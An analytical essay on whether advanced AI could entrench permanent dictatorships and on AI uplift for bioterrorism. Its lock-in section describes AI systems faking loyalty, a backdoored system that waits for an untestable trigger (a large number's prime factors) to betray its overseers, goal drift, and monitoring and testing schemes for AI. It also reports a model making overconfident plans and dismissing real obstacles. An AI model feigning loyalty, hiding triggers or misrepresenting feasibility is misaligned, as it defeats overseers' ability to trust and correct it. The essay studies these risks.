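Ending ageing would let a ruler avoid natural succession. In Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described estimating the effect by applying a Cox proportional hazards model to a database of political leaders. This type of model estimates how a characteristic such as age multiplies the risk of losing power at each point in a reign. Authoritarian rulers stayed in power for about 12 years on average, and he estimated that without ageing they would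 have stayed four years longer.

The gain is small because relatively few dictators hold power until they die of old age. Most lose it to the people around them. Sandberg found that the risk of losing power is high at first, declines as the ruler gets rid of competitors, and then slowly rises again, partly because of ageing. He called his work "a little statistical model", and in 2023 *AGI and Lock-in* still described the published results as forthcoming. His estimate therefore deserves less weight than one whose methods other researchers have examined.

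Caplan gave an 80 percent chance that Stalin, if he had not aged, would still be ruling Russia in 2018, 65 years after his death. A ruler with a constant risk of losing power and an expected 16 years in office would have less than a 2 percent chance of lasting that long. Stalin's risk was surely lower, since he had already killed or intimidated his competitors. But Caplan's estimate requires an annual risk of only about a third of one percent from all causes, including wars, accidents and plots by frightened deputies. That seems too low, even for a ruler with Stalin's grip on power.

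Sandberg's average can also hide a few extremely long reigns, which are the cases that matter most. The discussion of *Against immortality?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, raises the possibility that 2 percent of dictators could establish an unbreakable hold on their countries and keep it for a thousand years or more. Historical data could not show this, because ageing would have killed any such ruler long before then. If the 2 percent figure were right, these rulers alone would add about 20 years to the average. Even a true average gain of four years could mean that one dictator in 250 ruled for another thousand years while the rest gained nothing.

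One reply in that discussion is that opponents would live longer too, and would outnumber the dictators. But a ruler can imprison or kill the most capable opponents, while opponents may have to defeat the whole security service to remove the ruler. The benefit to opponents of living longer depends mainly on whether they are free to organise.

Nyrup finds in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has also risen, from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Ageing may therefore be a greater threat to current dictators than to most of those in the historical data, and ending ageing might extend their rule by more than four years.

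#### What life extension would have to do

Rulers have long wanted to live longer. Stalin had a life-extension programme, and Al Habtoor Research Centre's *The Politics of Longevity* notes that Putin's conversation with Xi about organ replacement coincided with a $26 billion Russian state initiative and work on printing human organs. AI would have to speed up medicine enough to slow or reverse ageing within the ruler's lifetime. A new heart does not cure dementia, so replacing organs would be only a partial solution.

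An ageless ruler could still die in an accident or be assassinated. A person whose risk of death stayed at that of a healthy young adult, roughly one in a thousand a year, would live about a thousand years on average. A careful ruler might live longer, but the risk of losing power in other ways would usually be much higher than the risk of dying.

Longer lives could change those other risks too. Supporters of a visibly dying ruler have a reason to look for a new patron, so good health would make the ruler more secure. But ambitious deputies, who can now wait for an old ruler to die, would lose that hope if the ruler never did. Sandberg expects people close to a dictator to get fed up with waiting. Life extension without obedient machines might therefore lead to more coups.

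### AI successors and copied minds

A regime could also solve the succession problem by leaving power to an AI system. 80,000 Hours describes a dictator who gives one full control of the state's armed forces, surveillance and cybersecurity, with orders to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an AI system would not age, and that storing copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins.

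The machine might be a copy of the ruler made by whole-brain emulation, which would use a computer to reproduce the working of a person's brain in enough detail to think as that person would. Finnveden and his co-authors consider it plausible that this will become possible soon after AGI. If it doesn't, an AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with the ruler and study a huge record of the ruler's decisions. It could then predict what the ruler would have wanted in situations nobody had foreseen.

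Preparing a human heir has long been risky for dictators, because an heir with enough power to take over smoothly also has enough to seize power early. A properly aligned AI heir would have no ambitions of its own, so the ruler could prepare it openly. But the ruler would have to be very sure that the system was not just pretending to be loyal.

Emulation has a different weakness, because a copied dictator might be as ambitious as the original. A living ruler would have reason to fear a copy that thought itself the rightful leader. Several copies would start with the same aims but have different experiences, and each could claim to be the true ruler. The regime would need a rule for settling their disputes and a way to enforce it.

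Human supporters would also have to accept an AI successor's authority. A general who had obeyed Stalin out of fear might not obey an AI, especially if he controlled its electricity supply, and the engineers who maintained the system could issue orders in its name. An AI successor would therefore need machines that obey it.

A more modest option would need much less advanced AI. A regime could use AI to test human heirs for loyalty, watch them throughout their careers and remove any who changed their minds. This would reduce the chance of another Gorbachev but not eliminate it, because new leaders could change the monitoring once they took office.

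### Coups and revolts without human supporters

Finnveden and his co-authors distinguish internal rebellions that a regime's supporters join or don't resist from those that succeed despite the supporters' determined resistance. Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AGI would eliminate the first kind. To prevent the second, the regime would need to be so much stronger than its subjects that no uprising could win.

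Removing a ruler's need for human supporters would do more to keep him in power than ending ageing, since coups are the most common way for autocrats to lose power. Incumbents find it easier to keep power than outsiders do to seize it. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* counts 106 "autocoups" between 1945 and 2020, in which leaders already in office tried to extend their power illegally, and 86 succeeded. Yet the leaders who consolidated power this way still depended on human subordinates, and they lasted only about 10.8 years afterwards on average.

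### Foreign rivals and new inventions

Foreign conquest has ended even regimes that were secure at home. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. To remove this danger, AI would have to help a regime conquer or disarm its rivals, make its defences almost unbeatable, or establish a world government under its control. A nuclear arsenal can already deter invasion, but it cannot stop a foreign country from helping rebels or offering the regime's citizens a better life.

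New inventions can also undermine a ruling system without an invasion. Finnveden and his co-authors cite agriculture, which favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. Over centuries, some invention might give a dissident group an advantage the regime had not prepared for.

Advanced AI would make this danger worse at first. If it sped up research and social change as much as its proponents expect, a ruler might face as many upheavals in a few years as earlier rulers faced in a lifetime. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that leaders would therefore have a selfish reason to invest in stability early, just to survive and keep power during their natural lives.

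The danger that rivals could use a new invention to overtake a regime might disappear once people had discovered all major technologies, a condition known as technological maturity. A regime might be safe sooner if it already controlled most of the world's economy and vast numbers of loyal AI systems, because a powerless group would then need an extraordinary invention to overtake it. The regime could also restrict or stop research.

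A regime could end disruptive invention without weakening itself only if it had no serious rivals or its rivals kept the same ban. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but its government decided to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A dictatorship that banned dangerous research would similarly risk defeat by a country that continued it.

### Does permanent rule need a single world power?

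*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a regime could last for millions of years, but it assumes a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic superiority. 80,000 Hours, however, thinks totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a regime that entrenches itself in one of the great powers.

Amodei also thinks that dictatorships could last without conquering everyone. Even if several powers have equally good AI and none can defeat the others, the world could split into autocratic blocs like those in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each government could use its AI against its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with.

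Caplan's argument implies that such blocs would be less stable if one of them were free. Its prosperity could lead elites in the other blocs to lose faith in their own systems, and a bloc that cut off contact would fall behind. But Orwell's three superstates are all totalitarian, so none offers an attractive alternative. If every bloc is a dictatorship, Caplan's dilemma mostly disappears, although rulers would still fear falling behind in a war. He and Amodei can therefore both be right, and the blocs' stability depends largely on whether at least one powerful free society survives.

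Advanced AI might weaken Caplan's dilemma even then. The Soviet Union needed human scientists, diplomats and managers who knew about the outside world. A regime with AGI could use machines to read foreign research and negotiate with foreign companies, while its human elite saw only what the regime approved. The elite's loss of faith would also matter less if machines ran the country. With weaker AI, the regime would still need well-informed people, so it would face the same dilemma.

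A free bloc could also try to weaken a dictatorship directly. Amodei wants democracies to use AI in their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and hopes that a democratic coalition with the best AI could contain them. The regime would have to defend its AI systems for as long as the rivalry lasted, because one successful attack on the systems commanding its army could end its rule, even after centuries.

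War poses a similar problem. A bloc with only a 0.5 percent chance of decisive defeat each year would have about an 8 percent chance of avoiding defeat for 500 years. Nuclear deterrence might make the annual risk much lower, but each bloc would then depend on its enemies staying cautious for centuries.

Rival dictators might remove that risk by agreement. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that powers with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise, then give those systems enough military force to uphold it. They present this as a general way for nations to make binding commitments, but dictators could use it to guarantee one another's rule. Each could keep their own territory and ideology while the shared system prevented war, restricted dangerous research and crushed any new rival. The world would then have a single dominant power without any dictator having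 conquered the others.

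## How a regime could keep its aims unchanged for very long periods

A regime with no rivals left could still change from within, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev. To keep its founder's aims for centuries, it would have to pass them on unchanged. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make this possible for a wide variety of aims, good or bad, and for at least millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that anyone will build such a regime.

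The regime would store its aims in AI systems, keep those systems loyal while they learned about a changing world, and stop disasters or opponents from destroying them. Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but are less certain about loyalty. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though they can't show that they have found every possible cause of drift.

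### Storing aims in minds

Written instructions preserve little of what their writers thought. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have said about a moral problem created by modern technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. An AI system that understood a founder's aims could answer questions about new cases. The same method could preserve aims other than a dictator's, such as a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion or a rule that people must decide things democratically.

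MacAskill describes in his essay for Forethought how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It lets the AGI run the country, or designs all military and police robots to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
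4. It restarts the original version from time to time to check that the working versions, which learn and change, still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. The robots would also look for anyone trying to build an army not loyal to the constitution.

An AI-enforced agreement between rival powers would also work only if each could verify that the other's robots would obey it. MacAskill thinks better methods of reading an AI system's internal workings could make this possible in principle. But in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked for software that would appear to check honestly whether a country was dismantling real nuclear weapons, while secretly letting it cheat. The winning program changed how much data it analysed,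 so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a weapon. An AGI would be much harder to inspect than that program.

### Protecting stored aims from errors

Computers occasionally corrupt data. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and trust the majority when they disagree. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and errors in different copies are unrelated. The majority of three copies is wrong only if at least two of them are:

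3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent

More copies reduce the risk very quickly:

| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent |
| 3 | 0.03 percent |
| 5 | 0.001 percent |
| 7 | 0.00003 percent |
| 21 | about 3 in 100 quadrillion |

If these are annual risks, the regime could compare its copies every year and repair any that differed from the majority. With five copies, this method would fail about once every 100,000 years on average. With 21 copies, the chance of a failure in a million years would be about 3 in 100 billion.

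An AI mind contains far more than one instruction, but engineers have more efficient methods than simple copying. A theorem in information theory shows that, for long enough messages, storage equal to a fixed multiple of the message's length can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. Errors could also build up during long calculations, but a computer can prevent this by performing each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

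#### When every copy has the same fault

This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance each year that something corrupts every copy at once. A set of five copies would then fail about 100 times as often as before, and adding a million more wouldn't help. The instruction would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years.

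Some shared faults are easy to avoid. A meteor that hit a datacentre would destroy everything inside, so the regime would keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that events large enough to damage many copies are usually rare and easy to notice. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Keeping copies far apart would not protect against a flaw that every copy had from the start. If the original AGI misunderstood its founder or had a hidden loyalty to one of its programmers, error correction would preserve that flaw. The copies would also agree with one another, so a majority vote would not reveal it.

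### Keeping a learning system loyal

The regime would first have to solve the alignment problem, at least for its own AI. Finnveden and his co-authors think this is probably possible with enough time and investment, because lock-in requires only a relatively simple version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so the regime would not have to control anything much cleverer than its own experts. It could ban competing AI and then use safe methods that would be too slow or expensive for a company in a race. The AI's aims would not have to match the regime's perfectly either. A founder might prefer an AI that mostly shared his aims to a long line of human heirs whose aims each differed a little from those of the last.

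Error correction makes a computer run its program correctly, but even a well-aligned system that is running correctly might learn something that alters its aims. This would not be a problem if an AGI's goals were separate from its knowledge, like a file that nobody edits. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions mixed up with everything else we know, and an AGI's might too.

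Goals also rely on concepts whose meaning can change. An AGI ordered to protect "the nation" might one day have to decide whether the nation includes people who exist only as software.

#### Resetting, supervising and testing

A regime could limit drift in its AI systems by resetting them. It could return a system that did routine work to a tested state every night, so the system would have only a day to change. This wouldn't work for a system that needed months to solve a research problem. Instead, copies with less exposure to the problem could supervise that system, approve each new design and repeatedly test its loyalty.

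The testers could put a system through simulated crises, including fake opportunities to betray the regime. If they were at least as capable as the system, they should be able to spot any clue that would let it recognise a test. They could also study its internal workings for signs that it was trying to find out whether the situation was real.

Some betrayals would be very hard to provoke in a test. A disloyal system could wait to act until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular very large number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers might have no feasible way to find them and so could not produce the signal. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest extra supervision whenever a system receives an input that nobody could have tested. Examining the system's internal workings might also reveal the plan, though they are significantly uncertain about how readable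 future AGI will be.

#### Asking the original

For difficult decisions, the regime could restart copies of the original AI and ask them what to do. These copies would not have been changed by centuries of learning, but someone would have to brief them on the modern world, and the briefing could influence their answers. To check for this, the regime could give several copies the same facts in different orders and see whether they agreed. The copies could also discuss how to brief further copies.

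If the AI's answer depended on the order in which it was briefed, or if a less informed copy strongly objected to what a better informed one had decided, the regime would know that something might be wrong. It could then redesign the system, or choose a safe but imperfect option and keep its AI away from the subject in future.

These checks detect disagreement, which is not always drift. Suppose a founder banned trade with a neighbouring country because it was hostile, and 300 years later the neighbour is friendly. An AI that lifts the ban may be following the founder's purpose, even though it departs from the founder's words. The founder might never have considered the question, so there may be no original answer to preserve. The regime could still keep its policy stable by choosing one interpretation and making every system follow it, but over many such decisions the result might be something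 the founder would have hated.

#### What experiments on AI agents have found

Current AI agents provide a little evidence about drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents that had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models generally kept to this goal even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the records of weaker agents that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift.

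If a regime relies on AI supervisors, a supervisor that reads everything a disloyal system has written might become disloyal too. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests guarding against this by having supervisors check a system's results without following all of its reasoning. If a few testers remained unaffected and raised the alarm, the regime could reset both the system and the other testers.

*Drift No More?* (2025) is more encouraging for a ruler seeking permanent power. It measures how far language models depart from their instructions during long conversations, using text-rewriting tasks and simulated users. The drift levelled off, and reminders lowered the level at which it settled. However, a system that always departs slightly from its instructions might still make a disastrous decision if it governs for long enough.

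Both papers are about drift caused by text in a model's context window, which a regime could delete. An AI system that governed for a century would probably also need to learn by making lasting changes to its own parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether its aims would survive.

### Surviving disasters and opponents

*AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. At that rate, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. A regime run by machines could do better, because human diseases would not infect its computers and it could prepare for the years of darkness that might follow an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption by relying on nuclear power or stored fuel. It would have to protect chip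 factories and power stations as well as its data, since a stored mind needs a machine to run it.

Human opponents would be a more frequent danger. In the most extreme surveillance that Finnveden and his co-authors consider, short of replacing the population, one loyal AGI watches each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person would have cost about $88,000 a year, roughly seven times the world's average output per person. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a 100-fold fall, the cost would be less than $900 a year, and an economy run by AGI might also be much richer.

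A dominant regime might not need to watch people closely. It would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space to found one. It might let them criticise it freely, because its loyal army of machines would not join a rebellion. It would have reason to censor them only if some argument or piece of information could change its AI systems' aims.

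Finnveden and his co-authors say they are most uncertain here about cybersecurity. A single hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised state, but not in a world of many governments. An army whose robots all come from one AI project is similarly vulnerable to a shared fault. The regime could use several different designs, but these would be more likely to interpret its aims differently, so it would have to accept some risk of either universal failure or internal conflict. The argument about defence therefore seems less solid to me than the argument about storage.

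### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime wouldn't need all of these protections from the beginning. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very likely keep themselves in power for ten years. During that time they find ways to stay for another 20 years, during which they find ways to stay for another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged.

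The arithmetic depends on how quickly the risk falls. A regime with a constant 10 percent risk of collapse per decade has about a 35 percent chance of surviving for a century (0.9 to the power of 10) and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of surviving for a millennium. Now suppose that each period is twice as long as the last and carries half the risk:

| Period | Length | Risk of collapse in the period | Chance of surviving to its end |
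|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| 2 | 20 years | 5 percent | 85.5 percent |
| 3 | 40 years | 2.5 percent | 83.4 percent |
| 4 | 80 years | 1.25 percent | 82.3 percent |
| 5 | 160 years | 0.625 percent | 81.8 percent |
| All later periods | unlimited | halves each time | about 81 percent |

Most of the danger to a regime comes in its first 30 years. If it survives them, it has about a 95 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. Even if the risk in the first ten years were 50 percent, the regime would have about a 29 percent chance of lasting indefinitely, provided the risk then halved every ten years.

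A note to the essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series gives the general rule. If h(t) is the risk of collapse at time t, then:

chance of surviving until time T = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

A regime can last forever only if its total risk of falling, added up over all future time, is finite. This means, roughly, that the annual risk must decrease faster than 1/t, where t is time. The risk in the table decreases fast enough, dropping to a quarter each time the period doubles. If each period doubled in length but still carried a 10 percent risk, the annual risk would only halve. The regime would then eventually fall, though it would have a 48 percent chance of lasting about 1,270 years and a 17 percent chance of lasting 1.3 million.

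There is no historical example of a regime whose risk kept falling like this. In Sandberg's data on dictators, the risk eventually rose again. A small risk that the regime could never remove would also limit how long it was likely to last. If an unknown flaw in its software, for example, created a constant 0.01 percent risk each year, the regime would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, which is near-permanent by human standards, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

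A regime could start to entrench its aims without planning to rule forever. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* points out that a group might at first secure only its own position, and later start to fix particular laws or values. The point of no return could therefore come before anyone had the technology for permanent rule. The same gradual process could also do good. For example, a country leading in AI might pause development for a month, decide it needed longer to think, and extend the pause several times.

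### Would evolution or competition change the regime?

In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any regime could last more than a hundred generations, because both rulers and subjects would evolve. He argues that an AI ruler with fixed goals would be "static and brittle", and the people it oppressed would eventually find its weaknesses, as gazelles evolve new ways of escaping from cheetahs. If the AI adapted quickly enough to keep up with them, he thinks its goals would change and its original form of oppression would not be permanent.

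Miller's dilemma assumes that an AI system can't change its methods without changing its goals. But a chess program can learn new openings and still play for checkmate. It is not yet known whether an AGI could do the same for thousands of years without its goals drifting, and evolution adds little to that question. Human evolution is also very slow. A hundred generations take about 2,500 years, so Miller's argument doesn't rule out a regime that lasts for several centuries.

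One reply to Miller is that AI might develop too quickly for humans to evolve any useful defence. Another is that animals' bodies have controlled their own cells for hundreds of millions of years, although any cell can mutate and become cancerous. But this comparison also partly supports Miller. Cancer kills many animals, and their species survive because other members remain, whereas a world regime would have no replacement.

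The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a long life does not keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that one power will take over the world, and if none does, competition will continue.

Old software usually stops working because the machines and programs around it change. A regime could avoid this by preserving the whole system or simulating it on newer machines. Firms and nations change partly because new people join them, which would not happen in the same way if copies of one AI did all the important jobs. Hanson's doubts about world conquest are a more serious objection, because Finnveden and his co-authors assume a dominant institution from the start.

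#### Futures that nobody chooses

Assadi uses the spread of farming to illustrate what continued competition might do. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win territorial conflicts. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although probably few people would have chosen this. Assadi calls a future shaped by such competition an "evolutionary future". Digital minds might similarly evolve to work harder or fear failure more, because those that did would outcompete the rest.

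Three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or a large and lasting advantage for defenders, who could then ignore their competitors. If competition inevitably takes over without any of them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given that) × P(no strong defence, given both)

Someone who gave each of the three a 50 percent chance of existing would have to accept at least a 12.5 percent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi does not argue for a particular figure, but argues that ruling out such a future requires great confidence that at least one of the three will exist.

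To rule permanently, a dictator would also need to be safe from outside attack. A strong defensive advantage would be enough for a regime content with its own territory. MacAskill thinks groups that settled different star systems would probably have such an advantage, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances in full view.

Competition might also have less effect on values than it did in the past. It changes a regime's aims only if some aims make the regime more successful than others. AGI systems might be equally good at research and war whatever their ultimate goals, so a cruel regime could compete as well as a kind one. A regime could also put off using resources for its real aims until it had beaten its rivals or was safe from them. This would be harder if its aims put it at a disadvantage from the start, for example if it kept humans in charge of its army for the sake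 of tradition.

### Would reflection change the ruler's mind?

A ruler with centuries to think might come to regret tyranny. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that institutions that took philosophy seriously might end up with very similar aims, however different those aims were at first. If so, institutions could lock in many different sets of values only by refusing to think about some questions.

Assadi gives three reasons values might converge. Many political disagreements may be about facts that better research could settle. There may be moral truths that anyone can discover, as there are truths of physics. Or, even if no such truths exist, people may end up with similar values once they have thought about them carefully enough.

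In another essay in Forethought's series, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would happen. They argue that if there are moral truths, most people might find them strange or even alien. Someone could accept such a truth without acting on it, or avoid learning it so as not to feel obliged to act. If there are no moral truths, people who start with different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusion. Even two people who cared only about happiness might disagree about which experiences were best. Clever advisers might not help either. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

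Convergence seems even less likely under a dictatorship, because a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. MacAskill suggests that people may one day be able to alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a chosen belief, and a fanatical ruler might do so willingly. A regime that had already handed power to AI would be even harder to persuade, because the systems that kept its aims from drifting would treat any change in them as an error and reverse it.

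The objection is stronger if the ruler stays alive and in control, because a dictator could decide after 200 years to give up power, and the technology would not prevent it. But the world would then have to rely on one person being willing to reconsider after a lifetime of getting their own way.

### Can a regime afford to stand still?

A regime that feared drift in its aims could ban philosophy, stop scientific research and prevent almost all social change. Its AI systems would then encounter few new situations and have little to learn.

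The ageing sun will probably end complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, and a regime without the technology to leave would end too. Finnveden and his co-authors see at least a 20 percent probability that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they consider this more likely than not if no alien civilisation interferes. Hanson expects an encounter with aliens in roughly a billion years. Both limits are too distant to help anyone living under the regime in its first thousand years.

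Even a world government, with no foreign rivals to overtake it, would have to stop its own subjects from secretly inventing better technology than it had. If it kept using an old type of AI because that AI's goals were more stable, a small group with superior AI could become dangerous. It would also have only the defences that existed when progress stopped, so a weakness it had overlooked might remain for centuries.

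A regime that wanted to keep its aims unchanged would do best to advance until nobody could challenge it and only then stop. But its AI systems would be learning fastest and meeting the most unfamiliar situations while it was still advancing, so its aims would be most likely to drift before it could safely freeze them.

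## What terrorists could do with advanced AI and whether the damage would last

A single terrorist attack could do permanent damage only if it caused human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovered. Most of the evidence is about the earlier question of whether AI could help a small group make a biological weapon.

### The argument from ability and motive

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* that new technologies would let individuals cause mass destruction. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, but Joy expected that weapons based on genetics, nanotechnology or robotics would need neither rare materials nor large facilities.

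Amodei builds on Joy's essay to explain why the ability and the motive for mass killing have rarely gone together. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Rare exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the deadly letter attacks of 2001 in the United States. Amodei fears that AI could give an angry loner with no special training the skills of an expert, by guiding them through the whole process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

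Even a very rare motive matters if enough people have the ability. Suppose a million people are able to attempt an attack, and each has a one in ten million chance of trying in any given year. The chance of at least one attempt within ten years is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^(1,000,000 × 10) ≈ 63 percent

The result depends heavily on how many people are able to try, and an attempt is not the same as a success:

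| People able to try | Chance of an attempt within ten years | Chance of a success, if one attempt in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 100,000 | 9.5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 million | 63 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 million | over 99.9 percent | 9.5 percent |

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but an ideology or a famous attack can inspire many people at once, and a failed attempt can lead governments to tighten security. The chance of trying would also change as more people became able. If Amodei is right about experts, people who gained the ability from AI would be more likely to use it than those who already had it. But many of the people who gained it from AI might be too impulsive to work on anything for months.

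### What limited Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo expected the end of the world. It had thousands of members, including scientists, and by common estimates owned assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It spent years trying to make biological weapons and released some of what it made, but nobody is known to have died as a result. It did more harm with nerve gas, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Police raided the cult's buildings two days after the subway attack and arrested its leader within two months.

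The cult's scientists had little experience with such weapons and could not openly ask outsiders for help. The gas they used in Tokyo was impure because they had made it quickly, expecting a police raid. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, told TIME that a lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make biological weapons failed (*AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*).

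AI could have given the cult some of that expertise without the risk of consulting a stranger. It might also have let a smaller group do the work, with fewer people for the police to notice. But AI would not have made the leader patient or done the laboratory work, and it might have repeated a weakness the cult already had. When experts tested one of its models in 2026, Anthropic found that the model made optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until users challenged it. People who knew the subject caught its mistakes more often than people who didn't. A closed group that punishes doubt could be especially bad at using such an assistant.

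### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

"Uplift" is how much a tool raises someone's chance of completing a harmful task. By early 2025, AI had begun to beat specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on problem-solving questions in their own fields, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do lab work successfully.

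Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

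Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69 percent completed one basic task, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the group tended to get further through the remaining tasks before failing. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

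The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and combining the separate tasks into one project. Real attackers would have to do all three, so success on the tasks would not have shown that someone could make a weapon.

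Wrong answers from the models held the participants back, as did their own lack of hands-on skill. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the researchers, as saying the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Homeland Security Newswire reports that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later examined the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This makes the result less reassuring about newer AI, because better models should give fewer wrong answers, though hands-on skill may remain hard to learn from a screen. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that both obstacles mattered.

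#### Larger gains on a computer

AI helps beginners much more with computer-based tasks than with hands-on work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so the novices still got most answers wrong.

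On one difficult virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent and leading experts averaged 22 percent, the Hindustan Times reports. The newest models scored 55 to 61 percent alone. The novices therefore made the AI less effective, either by asking the wrong questions or by failing to recognise a good answer. Systems that plan and check their own work would depend less on the user's judgement. A review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

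Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Hong and colleagues' range includes a doubling but not a tripling. The two findings are compatible, especially because company trials have often tested written plans, which are easier to improve than experiments.

#### Trained scientists may gain more

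A terrorist group might recruit someone with a biology degree, as Aum Shinrikyo did. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI help for experts matters more than AI help for novices and will come first. Experts can recognise bad advice, and they already have the practical skills that novices lack.

Anthropic's trials suggest that AI can greatly improve plans on paper. In a virology trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in hugobowne's *Section 2*, participants without AI earned an average of 27 percent of the available marks, while the best-performing group with AI earned 68 percent. Plans made with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, and one can be enough to ruin an attack.

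In its September 2026 safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached this level, so it applied the protections it would use for a model that had. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new type of weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, because it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

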